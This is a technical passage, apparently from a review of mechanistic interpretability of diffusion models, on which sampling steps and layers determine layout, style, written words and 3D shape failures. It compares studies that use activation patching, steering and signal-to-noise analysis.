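The prediction ε_θ(z_t, c) depends on both the latent z_t and the text c. At a late step, it may hardly change when c changes but still depend heavily on z_t. If the latent already contains a blurred dog, the network can infer from the blur where the fur belongs and which way it lies, whether the prompt mentions a dog, a car or nothing. When Yi and colleagues removed the text, the network still ran at every remaining step, and its layers produced the finished detail. Balaji and colleagues trained separate networks for different noise levels because they believed late denoising, which depends little on the prompt, was different enough to need its own parameters.

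Switching prompts therefore can't show that a layer is idle. It measures the effect of changing the text, while replacing a layer's state measures the effect of changing everything the layer passes on. The difference is clear in a U-Net's self-attention layers, which receive no text directly. He and colleagues generated images from pairs of prompts, such as a cat and a dog wearing sunglasses, and exchanged the keys and values of one type of attention layer throughout the run. Over 100 trials, the exchange reproduced the other image's layout almost exactly in self-attention but not in cross-attention. The self-attention keys and values came from the other image as it formed, so exchanging them carried over much of that image.

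Visual content can also suppress the response to a new prompt. LongLive, a video model, generates a clip in pieces and stores features of earlier frames. *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* reports that these features weakened the model's response to a change of prompt, even after the researchers recomputed them under the new prompt, because the frames themselves kept the video close to its earlier content.

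A cross-attention layer can keep adding text features to the image features after the choice of prompt has stopped mattering. In SDXL, Kim found that the prompt's tokens receive between 77 and 80 per cent of the attention in these layers from the first step to the last, yet switching the prompt after the midpoint barely changes the image. Attention weights alone would suggest that the prompt matters equally throughout. In FLUX, attention to the text drops within the first few steps, so the weights are consistent with the results of switching the prompt.

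Removing such a cross-attention layer's output at a late step might well degrade the image, because the following layers were trained to use that output, while changing the prompt at the same step might do no harm. The results of replacing internal states and of switching the prompt should therefore differ most in the late steps. The size of that difference would help distinguish the information a layer takes from the image and the information it takes from the prompt.

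## Which steps matter when internal states are replaced?

Replacing or editing internal states changes an image's layout mainly in the first quarter to two-fifths of the sampling steps. Interventions affect style most in the middle of the run, and in the last fifth they change little except texture. For words written in the image, experimenters can usually leave the first few steps unedited without losing the word. These results come from different models, and experimenters limited their interventions to certain steps in different ways, which affects what each result can establish.

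### Bands, start sweeps and end sweeps

In a band test, the experimenter replaces a state only from sampling step a to step b. In a start sweep, the experimenter replaces it from step s to the end and tries later and later values of s. In an end sweep, the experimenter replaces it from step 1 to step e and varies e. Yi and colleagues did an end sweep for the whole prompt when they removed the text partway through generation.

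Sweeps are easy to misread. If starting the replacement at step 6 instead of step 5 lowers the effect by 0.2, then replacing the state at step 5 adds 0.2 when the state at every later step is also replaced. Replacing the state at step 5 alone might have a much larger or smaller effect. The table shows the results each design would give for four hypothetical layers, with the run divided into quarters.

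| Invented layer | Each quarter alone | Start sweep | End sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters only in the first quarter | Full effect in the first, none in the others | Effect disappears once the start skips the first quarter | Full effect after the first quarter |
| Can do its work in any quarter | Full effect in all four | Full effect even from the last quarter alone | Full effect after the first quarter |
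| Needs all four quarters | No effect in any | Effect disappears once the start skips the first quarter | No effect until the last quarter is included |
| Matters only in the last quarter | Full effect in the last, none in the others | Full effect even from the last quarter alone | No effect until the last quarter is included |

A layer that matters only in the first quarter gives the same result in an end sweep as a layer whose replacement has an effect in any quarter, and the same result in a start sweep as a layer that must be replaced throughout. Running both sweeps separates all four cases. Testing each quarter alone also separates them, provided the experimenter adds one run with replacement at every step to detect layers that must be replaced in all four quarters.

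### Layout early, style in the middle

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) make the broadest comparison of stages in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Ideally, each direction represents a recognisable concept, such as "dog" or "cartoon". They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run, each with 5,120 directions, and labelled directions with the objects that tended to appear where they were active.

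They then added these directions to the output of the attention block at the U-Net's narrowest point. This is steering rather than patching, since the directions don't come from another run and so contain no part of a clean picture.

For layout, they tried to confine an object to one quadrant of the image by adding its directions there and subtracting them everywhere else. They tested ten objects in all four quadrants and used a segmentation model to locate each object's centre of mass. An edit succeeded if that point lay in the chosen quadrant. For style, they added a single direction (for cartoons, for paintings, or for sea and sand) at every position, using 1,000 prompts. A style edit succeeded if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the words that labelled the direction.

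| Stage | Share of the run | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style similarity rose | Average change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | First 40% | 80% | 78% | +0.006 |
| Middle | Next 40% | 35% | 93% | +0.021 |
| Final | Last 20% | 23% | 69% | +0.007 |

Random placement would put the object in the right quadrant 25 per cent of the time, so the layout edit worked well early, slightly in the middle and not at all at the end. For style, an edit with no systematic effect would raise the similarity about half the time, so 78 and 69 per cent are weaker results than they seem. The average changes in those two cases were about a third of the change in the middle. In the example images, early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and edits at the end changed only small details of texture.

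The prompt-switching experiments did not show when style is determined. These results suggest that it is determined midway through the denoising run, at least for cartoons and paintings in one model.

In one failed layout edit, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a book to the top left during the middle stage. The large book stayed where it was, and a tea cup in the top left turned into a book. Positions were fixed by then, but a small object could still become something else of a similar size. Similarly, Balaji and colleagues' lemur could still become a lion partway through the run.

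The comparison between stages is weaker because the layout edits used different strength settings: 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. Each setting multiplies the size of the autoencoder's own activations, and the autoencoders differ, so a setting ten times as high doesn't necessarily make an edit ten times as strong. Still, the early edit may have succeeded partly because it was stronger. A much stronger edit in the middle stage would probably have ruined the image before it moved anything, since edits at 400 already caused visible distortions.

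For style, strength is a less likely explanation. The settings were similar (8, 10 and 10), and varying them widely for the cartoon direction didn't produce a consistent cartoon look in the early or final stage. The choice of directions is a bigger concern. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style directions by looking at example images for the middle step, then found counterparts at the other steps by comparing labels. Those labels list objects, which describe style poorly, so the early and final directions may have been worse matches. The final stage is also half as long as the others, so its edits had fewer steps to take effect.

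Tinaz and colleagues suggest that early edits needed so much strength because the U-Net's shortcuts carry information around the edited block and because the unconditional pass of classifier-free guidance doesn't contain the edit. The shortcuts are a plausible cause, but the unconditional pass is less convincing because, within a single step, guidance amplifies any change made only to the conditional prediction.

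The same study also shows that a layout can be predicted from internal states while later steps can still change it. Tinaz and colleagues used the states at the first step to predict which region each object in the prompt would occupy in the finished image. The shared area of the predicted and actual regions, divided by their combined area, was about 0.26. That is a rough match, but at this step the model's estimate of the final image contained nothing recognisable. Prediction accuracy levelled off around the middle of the run, yet steering in the early stage could still move the objects.

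### One quarter of the steps at a time

Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, did a cleaner band test, with bands of equal length and the same strength in each. They used Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a diffusion transformer with 60 blocks that edits an existing photograph according to a written instruction. The model represents the photograph as 4,096 tokens and the image it is generating as another 4,096, and all of them attend to each other and to the text. At chosen blocks and steps, Li and Ye blended the photograph's keys and values into those of the new image:

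K_new = α · K_photo + (1 − α) · K_image

and likewise for V. In the band test α was 0.3, and the blending took place in 15 blocks in the middle of the network, from block 30 onwards. Everything happens within one run, so this isn't causal tracing.

Each of the 100 edits received two scores. DINO-I measures how much the result resembles the original photograph, and CLIP-T measures how well it matches the instruction. The combined score is the average of the two.

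| Steps with blending (of 28) | DINO-I | CLIP-T | Combined score | Share of the all-step gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5565 | 0.2193 | 0.3879 | 0% |
| 1–7 | 0.5838 | 0.2206 | 0.4022 | 96% |
| 8–14 | 0.5582 | 0.2188 | 0.3885 | 4% |
| 15–21 | 0.5582 | 0.2187 | 0.3884 | 3% |
| 22–28 | 0.5579 | 0.2194 | 0.3886 | 5% |
| All 28 | 0.5852 | 0.2203 | 0.4028 | 100% |

Li and Ye write that the first seven steps recover 99 per cent of the gain. The share calculated from their figures is 96 per cent (0.0143 out of 0.0149), which doesn't change the conclusion. The gains from the four bands add up to 108 per cent of the all-step gain, so the effects are close to additive. The sum would have been near 400 per cent if the layer could have its full effect in any one band, and near zero if it needed all four.

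About 95 per cent of the first band's gain comes from DINO-I, so the test mostly measures when the model can adopt the photograph's structure rather than when it follows the instruction. Li and Ye acknowledge that a sceptic could say the blending makes the model more conservative. When they blended in the first 15 or the last 15 blocks, the model nearly copied the photograph and ignored the instruction. These failed edits got much higher combined scores, 0.49 and 0.51, because the score rewards copying. Other scores have their own biases.

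The near-zero results after step 7 are for α = 0.3. By then the new image may already resemble the photograph in most places, in which case blending 30 per cent of one into the other would change very little. Stronger blending might have had an effect at later steps, though blending at α = 0.7 across all steps lowered the likeness to the photograph to 0.44, well below the baseline.

The results for each band are also averaged over six kinds of edit, from replacing an object to changing the style. Style edits benefited most from the blending overall. If style settles later than layout, as Tinaz and colleagues found, blending in the second band might affect style edits even though it doesn't change the average. The choice of blocks raises a similar problem, because Li and Ye chose them using blending at every step and then varied the steps only for those blocks. A block outside that range could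 matter at other steps, and only a grid that varies blocks and steps together, as in work on 3D models, would reveal it.

### A later start for written words

The result is different for words shown in images, such as those on signs and book covers. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine which word appears. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in that word, such as a sign that says "love" and a sign that says "stop". They ran the model on one prompt and stored the keys and values that each attention layer computed from the prompt text. Then they generated an image from the other prompt, replacing those keys and values with the stored ones in one layer at a time. This is activation patching using a different word instead of a damaged one.

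Patching only the text part makes the method usable in Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), which has joint attention. In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, the patch contains only text, as in LocoGen. In SD3, text and image features mix between blocks, so the stored keys and values may also include information from the other image, which would make an effect at a late step harder to interpret.

Staniszewski and colleagues found that 3 of 70 attention layers controlled which word appeared in the image in SDXL, 1 of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and 1 of 24 in SD3. Earlier tracing across all denoising steps found no layer that stood out in DeepFloyd, but those experiments tested other attributes and restored whole layer outputs.

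They used two main measures.

- OCR F1 shows how well the letters that text-recognition software finds in the image match the letters of the intended word (1 is a perfect match).
- SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure with the original image (1 means identical), so a high value means that the rest of the picture survived.

In SDXL, the F1 score for the new word was 0.19 with no patching, since unrelated words share some letters, and 0.34 with all 70 layers patched. Patching only the three selected layers gave 0.32, which is 87 per cent of the full increase, and kept SSIM at 0.90 instead of 0.72. These layers also seem to respond only to the word, because the background still followed the original prompt when the new prompt described a different scene too.

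The researchers then varied the step at which they began patching these layers. They report that starting later preserved the picture better and also improved the word, up to an optimum that differed between models. The starts they chose are still very early, skipping the first 4 of 50 steps in SDXL, the first 2 of 50 in DeepFloyd IF and the first 2 of 28 in SD3. The table compares patching from step 1 with patching from the chosen start on 300 simple prompts, which ask for a sign with a word, and 300 varied prompts, which describe richer scenes.

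| Model and prompts | F1, from step 1 | F1, later start | SSIM, from step 1 | SSIM, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, simple | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SDXL, varied | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DeepFloyd IF, simple | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| DeepFloyd IF, varied | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| SD3, simple | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| SD3, varied | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

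These results support only part of the claim. The picture is usually preserved slightly better with the later start, but the F1 score for the word hardly changes in five of the six rows and falls sharply in the other. For SD3 on the varied prompts, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the detected text into the intended word fell from 61 to 43, a clear improvement that F1 does not capture.

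SDXL and DeepFloyd IF probably don't need the new word in the first few steps. SD3 apparently does when the image is just a sign. The word may take up so much of the image that its letters are part of the layout, but DeepFloyd IF showed no loss on the same prompts, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Li and Ye's results conflict less with those of Staniszewski and colleagues than they seem to. The former seem to favor replacing states as early as possible and the latter seem to favor waiting, but the wait is short. In SD3, the later start skips two steps, so the patching still covers five of the first seven. In SDXL, it skips 8 per cent of the run, while Li and Ye's first band covers 25 per cent. The settings chosen in the start sweep are consistent with the idea that replacing states has most of its effect in the first quarter of the run.

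The two studies also use scores that favor opposite effects on layout. Staniszewski and colleagues want to change one word and keep the rest of the picture, so SSIM falls if a patch at step 1 disturbs the layout. Li and Ye want the new image to take on the layout of a photograph, so an early change to the layout raises DINO-I. If early steps determine layout, as experiments by Tinaz and colleagues suggest, replacing states later should raise SSIM in the first case and lower DINO-I in the second.

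The designs would allow both results even if both experiments used the same attribute and score. The start sweep shows that patching from step 3 or 5 onwards is usually enough to change the word, but it doesn't show when the patching could stop. The word in SDXL might be settled by step 12, or it could still change at step 40. Li and Ye's band test shows that the first seven steps are nearly enough to produce the gain and that no other band of seven comes close. It doesn't show whether all seven are needed, since starting at step 3 might give the same result.

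Testing written words in separate bands of steps would fill the gap with little computing. An experimenter could patch the one decisive layer of SD3 in steps 1–7, 8–14, 15–21 and 22–28, using the 300 simple test prompts. This would produce 1,200 images and take about five hours at the 15 seconds per edit that Staniszewski and colleagues report. If the word changed only when the second band was patched, that would be good evidence that words are determined after layout. If it changed only when the first band was patched, the two experiments would also agree about timing.

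### Activity is not influence

Some studies infer when a component matters from how active it is at each step. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) assigns attention heads to stages of denoising by how much their activations vary at four timesteps. The paper removes layers only at t = 300, so the removals can't test whether a layer matters more at one step than at another.

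Measuring the size of an activation is a poor substitute for intervening on it. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, examined what block 18 of FLUX.1 adds to the image features. At a few positions, the addition was 120 to 160 times as large as at a typical one. Zeroing it at those positions left the image visually unchanged, but zeroing it at every position removed the attribute they were studying, such as curly hair.

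That test identifies an important block but doesn't compare steps. Butt and colleagues then used a one-step version of FLUX.1 to learn how the block's output changes with an attribute, such as from straight to curly hair. Steering the output with this learned change also worked with 4 steps and in a version that takes 50. Steering learned at a single noise level therefore carries over to longer runs, but the result doesn't show which of the 50 steps made the hair curl. Applying the steering to one range of steps at a time would be a simple way to find out.

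## Why would layout settle before detail?

Layout settles before texture mainly because the forward process adds equally strong noise at every scale, while the large-scale structure of a natural image is much stronger than its fine detail. The large-scale structure therefore emerges from the noise first during generation. Once it has emerged, the network can infer it from the latent, and repairing the prompt does little to reverse it.

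### Signal and noise at each scale

One can write any image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves (low frequencies) carry the layout and lighting, while narrow waves (high frequencies) carry edges, hair and grain. In natural images, the power of a wave, meaning its average squared size, falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, according to *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022). Waves ten times narrower therefore have about a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, write the signal-to-noise ratio of frequency i at timestep t as

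SNR_i(t) = ᾱ_t · C_i / (1 − ᾱ_t)

where C_i is the power of that frequency in the training images. At every timestep the ratio is higher for low frequencies. Adding noise thus destroys detail first, and generation, which runs the other way, recovers it last.

The order could also come from the network, which might learn large shapes more easily. To test the role of the noise, Falck and colleagues trained models with noise whose power matched the images' power at each frequency, so that all frequencies had the same signal-to-noise ratio. These models generated all frequencies at the same time. Their image quality was about equal to that of models trained with ordinary noise, as measured by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). For church photographs and 1,000 steps, FID was 19.8 with matched noise and 23.2 with ordinary noise under one schedule,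 and 24.1 with matched noise and 20.1 with ordinary noise under another.

This is good evidence that the noise causes the order, though the models were small and had no prompts. Causal tracing on such a model would be a useful further test, because a layer's effects on layout and texture should occur at the same steps if the noise causes the order.

Stable Diffusion denoises latents instead of pixels, so the argument applies to it only if latents have a similar imbalance. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports that the power of the latents in recent image and video models also falls rapidly with frequency.

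### A feature with two possible values

To see what this means for restoration, suppose that a patch of the image is equally likely to be brighter or darker than its surroundings. Call the two values +a and −a, where a is the patch's strength relative to the noise. If the patch covers n pixels and each differs from the surroundings by b, then a = b√n, because the pixels' signals add up while their independent noise partly cancels. With b = 0.3, a patch of 100 pixels has a = 3 and a single pixel has a = 0.3.

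Given the noisy value x_t, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

x̂_0 = a · tanh( a√ᾱ · x_t / (1 − ᾱ) )

If the true value is +a, then x_t is a√ᾱ on average, and at that value the argument of tanh is a²ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ). This is the signal-to-noise ratio again, with a² as the signal power. Since tanh is close to 0 when its argument is close to 0 and approaches ±1 as the argument grows in either direction, the estimate is about halfway between the two possible values at high noise and close to one of them at low noise.

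The sign becomes readable when the ratio is about 1, where x_t has the right sign 84 per cent of the time. The ratio equals 1 when ᾱ = 1/(1 + a²), which is 0.10 for the coarse feature and about 0.92 for the fine one. The timesteps in the table are for the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues.

| Noise level | Coarse feature (a = 3): ratio | Right sign | Fine feature (a = 0.3): ratio | Right sign |
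|---|---|---|---|---|
| ᾱ = 0.10 (t ≈ 475) | 1 | 84% | 0.01 | 54% |
| ᾱ = 0.50 (t ≈ 260) | 9 | 99.9% | 0.09 | 62% |
| ᾱ ≈ 0.92 (t ≈ 90) | 100 | 100% | 1 | 84% |

Suppose the intact prompt makes +a 20 times as likely as −a. This adds ½ ln 20, or about 1.5, to the argument of tanh. The corrupted run lacks this term until the experimenter restores it at ᾱ = 0.5. By then, x_t has reached its average value for −a.

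The same restoration comes too late to change the estimate for the coarse feature, but it still changes the estimate for the fine one. The coarse feature's argument is now −9 + 1.5 = −7.5, and its estimate stays at −3.00. The fine feature's argument is now −0.09 + 1.5 = 1.41, and its estimate moves from −0.03 to +0.27.

The calculation assumes that the restoration supplies only information from the prompt. A copied layer state also carries features of the clean picture, which may be much stronger evidence for +a than the prompt is. Therefore, if repairing only the text late in the run changed the layout, that would contradict the theory, but the same result from copying a layer state would not.

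The fine feature also has fewer steps to form. If we count a feature as forming while its ratio rises from 0.1 to 10, the coarse feature forms between about t = 670 and t = 250, and the fine one between t = 250 and t = 25. If an experimenter divides the run into four equal bands, the coarse feature forms across the two middle bands and the fine one only in the last.

With a = 10, the threshold is at ᾱ = 0.01, or t ≈ 675, about a third of the way through the run. In the intervention experiments, layout mostly responded earlier than this, but a real layout covers far more than 100 pixels, which would move the threshold earlier.

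### One valley becomes two

The choice between +a and −a is most sensitive to small disturbances at a particular noise level. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) analyses the two-value case with a = 1, treating the latent as a particle moving in a landscape of hills and valleys. At high noise there is a single valley, with its lowest point at zero. When √ᾱ reaches 0.6436 (ᾱ ≈ 0.41), that point becomes a ridge with a valley on either side. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the landscape is the same on both sides but the particle ends up on only one.

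For other strengths, their general formula puts the split at ᾱ = √(a⁴ + 1) − a² in one dimension. This gives 0.06 for a = 3 and 0.91 for a = 0.3, close to the thresholds in the table.

Long before the split, random disturbances fade because the particle rolls back towards the middle. Long after it, they only move the particle around within its valley. Near the split, a tiny disturbance can determine which valley the particle enters. Raya and Ambrogioni looked for this behaviour in trained models by skipping the noisiest steps and starting from pure noise at lower and lower t. On all their image datasets, FID hardly changed at first, then worsened sharply once the starting point fell below a certain timestep.

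For tracing, this suggests that restoring a layer at a single step should have the largest effect close to the split if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. DDIM, which Basu and colleagues used, adds none. The equations for the two-value case imply that, without fresh noise, a small gap between two runs close to the midpoint widens from the start if a is greater than 1, but closes again if both runs end up in the same valley. The effect of restoring a coarse feature very early could therefore persist, provided the restoration moves the run across the midpoint.

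*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) illustrates the same contrast with two classes. The starting noise determines the class under deterministic sampling, whereas under a sampler whose result is independent of the starting noise, the class is decided only during a limited window of time. Tracing still makes sense in the deterministic case, because the starting noise determines the class only for a given prompt and an undisturbed network.

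Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, predict when the split occurs for real datasets. They measure Λ, the variance of the training images along the direction in which they vary most, and place the split where Λᾱ = 1. For large a, this is the same threshold as before, with Λ in place of a². To test the prediction, they trained models on pairs of classes, such as pandas and seashores. They stopped each generation partway, made two copies and continued them with different random noise. Copies made well before the predicted split ended in the same class about half the time, as expected by chance, while copies made well after it nearly always did. The change came near the predicted time in all five datasets.

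Their figures also show that Λ grows with image size. For ImageNet pictures, it was 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32. Four times as many pixels gave about four times the variance, as a = b√n implies, and the predicted split moved from ᾱ = 0.33 to 0.08. With the same noise schedule, the class of the same kind of picture should therefore settle at a noisier stage when the resolution is higher.

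*Critical windows* (2024) gave such intervals their name. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that for two Gaussian clusters, the window's width does not depend on the number of dimensions.

### The class changes abruptly, the details gradually

The two-value case leaves out how image features combine. A leopard has a head, the head has ears, and the ears have edges. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied how features at these levels survive noise. They added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen timestep, then denoised them with a diffusion model that takes no prompts. For 10,000 photographs, they compared an image classifier's internal states on the original and the new image.

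The similarity between the class scores of the original and new images dropped sharply at about half of the maximum timestep. In the classifier's early layers, which respond to small local features, similarity declined smoothly from low noise onwards. Beyond the halfway point, similarity was highest in these layers. The new images had a different class but still contained parts of the old ones, such as a sofa with armrests shaped like a car's headlights.

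Sclocchi and colleagues say this contradicts Ho and colleagues' observation that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. The disagreement may be partly about terms, because a simple feature in a classifier's early layers can still be large in scale. In one example, a butterfly inherited a leopard's colours, which can cover a large area.

To explain the sharp change, they built artificial data in the form of a tree. A class at the top produces s parts, each part produces s smaller parts, and so on down to the individual inputs. Random but fixed rules allow only a fraction f of the possible combinations of parts, so an ideal denoiser can use neighbouring parts to correct one that noise has garbled. If s · f is less than 1, there is a critical noise level. Below it, corrections outweigh errors at every level of the tree and the class survives, while above it, errors accumulate on the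 way up and the recovered class is no better than a guess. The more levels the tree has, the sharper the change. For the small parts at the bottom, the chance of survival changes smoothly with the noise.

A later experiment in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) used 344 images, with 128 noising and denoising runs for each. Changes in different parts of the image were most strongly correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 of the maximum timestep, somewhat noisier than the halfway point. The thesis identifies this range with the change of class.

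If restoration behaves the same way, a start sweep should show that the object's identity becomes unrecoverable within a few steps, while its texture does so more gradually. The forward-backward experiments don't test this directly because they remove information from the whole image and don't intervene on any layer.

### Coarse features are not always objects

Style can be a coarse feature that settles before some objects do. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added one attribute. They estimated at each noise level how well one could tell from the latent which prompt had produced it. Blue walls and a black-and-white look became distinguishable early, while a cat or a window became distinguishable late.

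In this case a style settled before an object, as the signal-to-noise account predicts, since a black-and-white look affects the colour of the entire picture and a cat occupies only a small part of it. Cartoon and painting styles also involve outlines and brushwork at smaller scales, and in the experiments of Tinaz and colleagues they responded to steering in the middle of the run. To predict when an attribute settles, an experimenter should therefore consider its contrast and the area it covers more than whether it is an object or a style.

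There were few prompts, and the estimates depend on the model's own predictions being well calibrated. Handke and colleagues also note that adding a word can change more of the image than intended. In their larger experiment, on ImageNet classes, the timing also differed between objects, with the model settling on "tiger shark" at high noise and on "paintbrush" much later. Using classifier-free guidance throughout the run shifted this timing to noisier steps, so tracing experiments with different guidance strengths may produce different windows for the same model.

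The order also depends on what the model denoises. In *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much giving the network a description of the image reduced its denoising error at each noise level. They supplied the class first, then a mask of the area the object covers, then the object's edges. The noise level at which an addition helps most indicates when that information enters the image.

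In pixel models, an object's shape (its mask) settled before its identity (its class). In a model that denoises features from the image-recognition network DINOv2, class came first, then mask, then edges, with peaks at signal-to-noise ratios of about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.17. The latent space of Stable Diffusion did not produce this clean order. For frequencies, Pan and colleagues confirmed the expected order in pixel models, from low to high. The coarse-to-fine rule therefore has stronger support for frequencies than for concepts such as class and shape.

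None of these theories predicts which layer is responsible, because they describe the best possible estimate at each noise level, which is the same whether a U-Net, a diffusion transformer or another network computes it. They can suggest which steps of a layer-step map should show an effect, but finding the layers takes an intervention. For example, *Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) used an intervention in a 3D model to trace a failure to one cross-attention output just before a split of this kind.

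## What does a complete map over layers and steps look like?

Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) made a full layer-step map for WaLa, a diffusion transformer that generates 3D shapes. In *From Circuits to Dynamics*, later retitled *Meltdown*, they copied clean states into a failing run one at a time, at every block and every sampling step. Of all the states computed inside a block, only the cross-attention output in block 4 at the first step fully repaired the shape.

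The map was feasible because WaLa needs only eight sampling steps. With 19 states in each of 32 blocks, it required 4,864 restored runs, or about 39,000 sampling steps, compared with an estimated 175,000 for one caption in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### A sphere that falls apart

WaLa and a second model, Make-A-Shape, reconstruct a surface from a sparse set of points on it, such as those from a scanner. The points replace the prompt. An encoder turns them into vectors, which enter the denoising network through cross-attention. Plattner and colleagues found that moving the points slightly along the surface can break the output into more than a hundred disconnected pieces, a failure they call Meltdown. When they deliberately searched for this failure, they found it in 90 to 100 per cent of shapes, depending on the model and dataset.

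For the tracing experiments they used a sphere of radius 1. The healthy run received 400 evenly spaced points. To make a failing input, they chose a target for each point by displacing it at random and putting it back on the sphere, then moved the original point a fraction ρ of the way to its target, with ρ from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0, WaLa produced one sphere. At ρ = 0.4 it produced about 140 pieces, although the average point had moved only about 0.05, roughly a third of the distance between neighbours.

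This case suits causal tracing better than a vase missing from a picture, because the failing input is still an ordinary one, 400 points on a sphere. Adding random numbers to a word's vector may instead give the model an input unlike any in its training data. Software can also measure the outcome by counting, without a caption or a similarity model. Plattner and colleagues used only the conditional prediction, so guidance doesn't complicate the interpretation of the patches. All 100 starting noises they tried at ρ = 0.4 gave a broken shape, so a repaired one is unlikely to be luck.

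### One cell in 512

Plattner and colleagues number the blocks from 0 to 31 and the eight sampling steps from t = 7 (pure noise) down to t = 0. The outputs of the self-attention and cross-attention layers make a grid of 32 × 8 × 2 = 512 cells. Only the clean output of the cross-attention layer in block 4 at step 1 (t = 7) made the sphere whole. They found the same cell with DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, though they list only one random seed for that test.

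They then extended the scan to 19 states per block and repeated it with three seeds. The 19 states include the queries and keys of both attention layers, the parameters through which the points adjust the normalisation layers, and the feed-forward layer. They also include the running state, which each block receives from the previous one, adds to and passes on. Some of the 19 are practically the same. For example, three lie at or next to the cross-attention output and gave identical results, so the scan contains fewer than 4,864 independent tests.

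If we exclude the running state, copying a clean state reconnected the shape in 8 of the 256 block-step cells. One was block 4 at step 1. The other seven were block 0 at steps 2 to 6 and block 31 at steps 6 and 7, and they involved the feed-forward layer and its input.

The last of these cells seems to contradict the paper's main text, which says that no state inside a block rescues the shape at t = 1 or t = 0. The detailed results in the appendix show that this is true for block 4, where none of the 19 states worked at either step. The claim is slightly too broad for the whole network, because the feed-forward path of block 31 worked at t = 1, although nothing inside any block worked at t = 0.

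At step 1 the map divides the network into three parts:

- In blocks 0 to 3, no copied state helped, except the running state as it left block 3.
- In block 4, the cross-attention output helped, and so did the running state on either side of the block.
- In blocks 5 to 31, only the running state helped.

After block 4, restoring one layer's output is no longer enough, because the running state already contains the corruption. Both runs still have the same latent at step 1, so the clean cross-attention output can't have carried over a partly formed sphere from the clean run.

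### One piece is not always a sphere

Counting pieces scores all these repairs equally, so Plattner and colleagues also measured the chamfer distance between each repaired shape and an ideal sphere, which is the average distance from the points of one surface to the nearest points of the other, taken in both directions. They also measured how much the radius varied over the surface.

| What the experimenters copied | Where | Chamfer distance | Variation in radius |
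|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (healthy run) | – | 0.0916 | 0.0058 |
| Cross-attention output | Block 4, step 1 | 0.0886 | 0.0058 |
| Running state | Blocks 5–31, step 1 | 0.0896 | 0.0062 |
| Running state | Steps 2–6 | 0.0977 | 0.0119 |
| Feed-forward path | Block 0, steps 2–6 | 0.0981 | 0.0126 |
| Feed-forward path | Block 31, steps 6–7 | 0.0967 | 0.0157 |
| Nothing (failing run) | – | 0.1118 | – |

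Repairs at step 1 gave spheres as good as the healthy run's. Later repairs gave single pieces that were less round and slightly too small. A repaired sphere can score better than the healthy run's, because the healthy run's sphere has a radius of 0.91 instead of 1. This does happen, which shows that the patch at block 4 didn't simply replay the healthy run.

The paper reports three seeds, but the numbers of repaired shapes behind this table fit two. Two cells, three positions and two seeds would give twelve repairs for block 31, of which six succeeded. So the one exception at t = 1 comes from a repair that apparently didn't work every time.

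A further experiment at block 4 produced worse cases. The cross-attention output is a table of 1,728 positions by 1,152 features, which a singular value decomposition writes as a sum of simple patterns, giving the size of each. Plattner and colleagues kept only the largest pattern and tried 100 starting noises. The outputs averaged 1.06 pieces, so at least 94 were in one piece. But their average chamfer distance was about 0.100, compared with 0.089 for proper repairs, and was close to the result of deleting the cross-attention output altogether. Success in this experiment also required a distance at least 0.01 below the failing run's, and 62 of the 100 outputs still passed.

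In WaLa, removing the damaged output is enough to reconnect the shape but not to restore it fully. The points also reach the network through 31 other cross-attention layers and the normalisation parameters of all 32 blocks.

### Random changes of the same size fail

Since small disturbances can tip a run near a split, block 4 might simply be a sensitive place, and the content of the clean state might hardly matter. To test this, Plattner and colleagues took the difference between the failing and the healthy cross-attention output, D = Y_fail − Y_healthy, and removed only part of it:

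Y_new = Y_fail − P_m(D)

Here P_m keeps the part of D that lies in its m strongest feature directions. Removing all of D would be ordinary patching. The comparison changes were exactly the same size but made in other ways.

| Change to the cross-attention output | Runs | Proper spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Remove D in its 5 strongest directions | 100 | 0 |
| Remove D in its 10 strongest directions | 100 | 76 |
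| Remove D in its 20 strongest directions | 100 | 100 |
| Remove D in its 50 strongest directions | 100 | 100 |
| Same-size change in random other directions | 1,200 | 0 |
| Same-size shrinking of the whole output | 400 | 0 |
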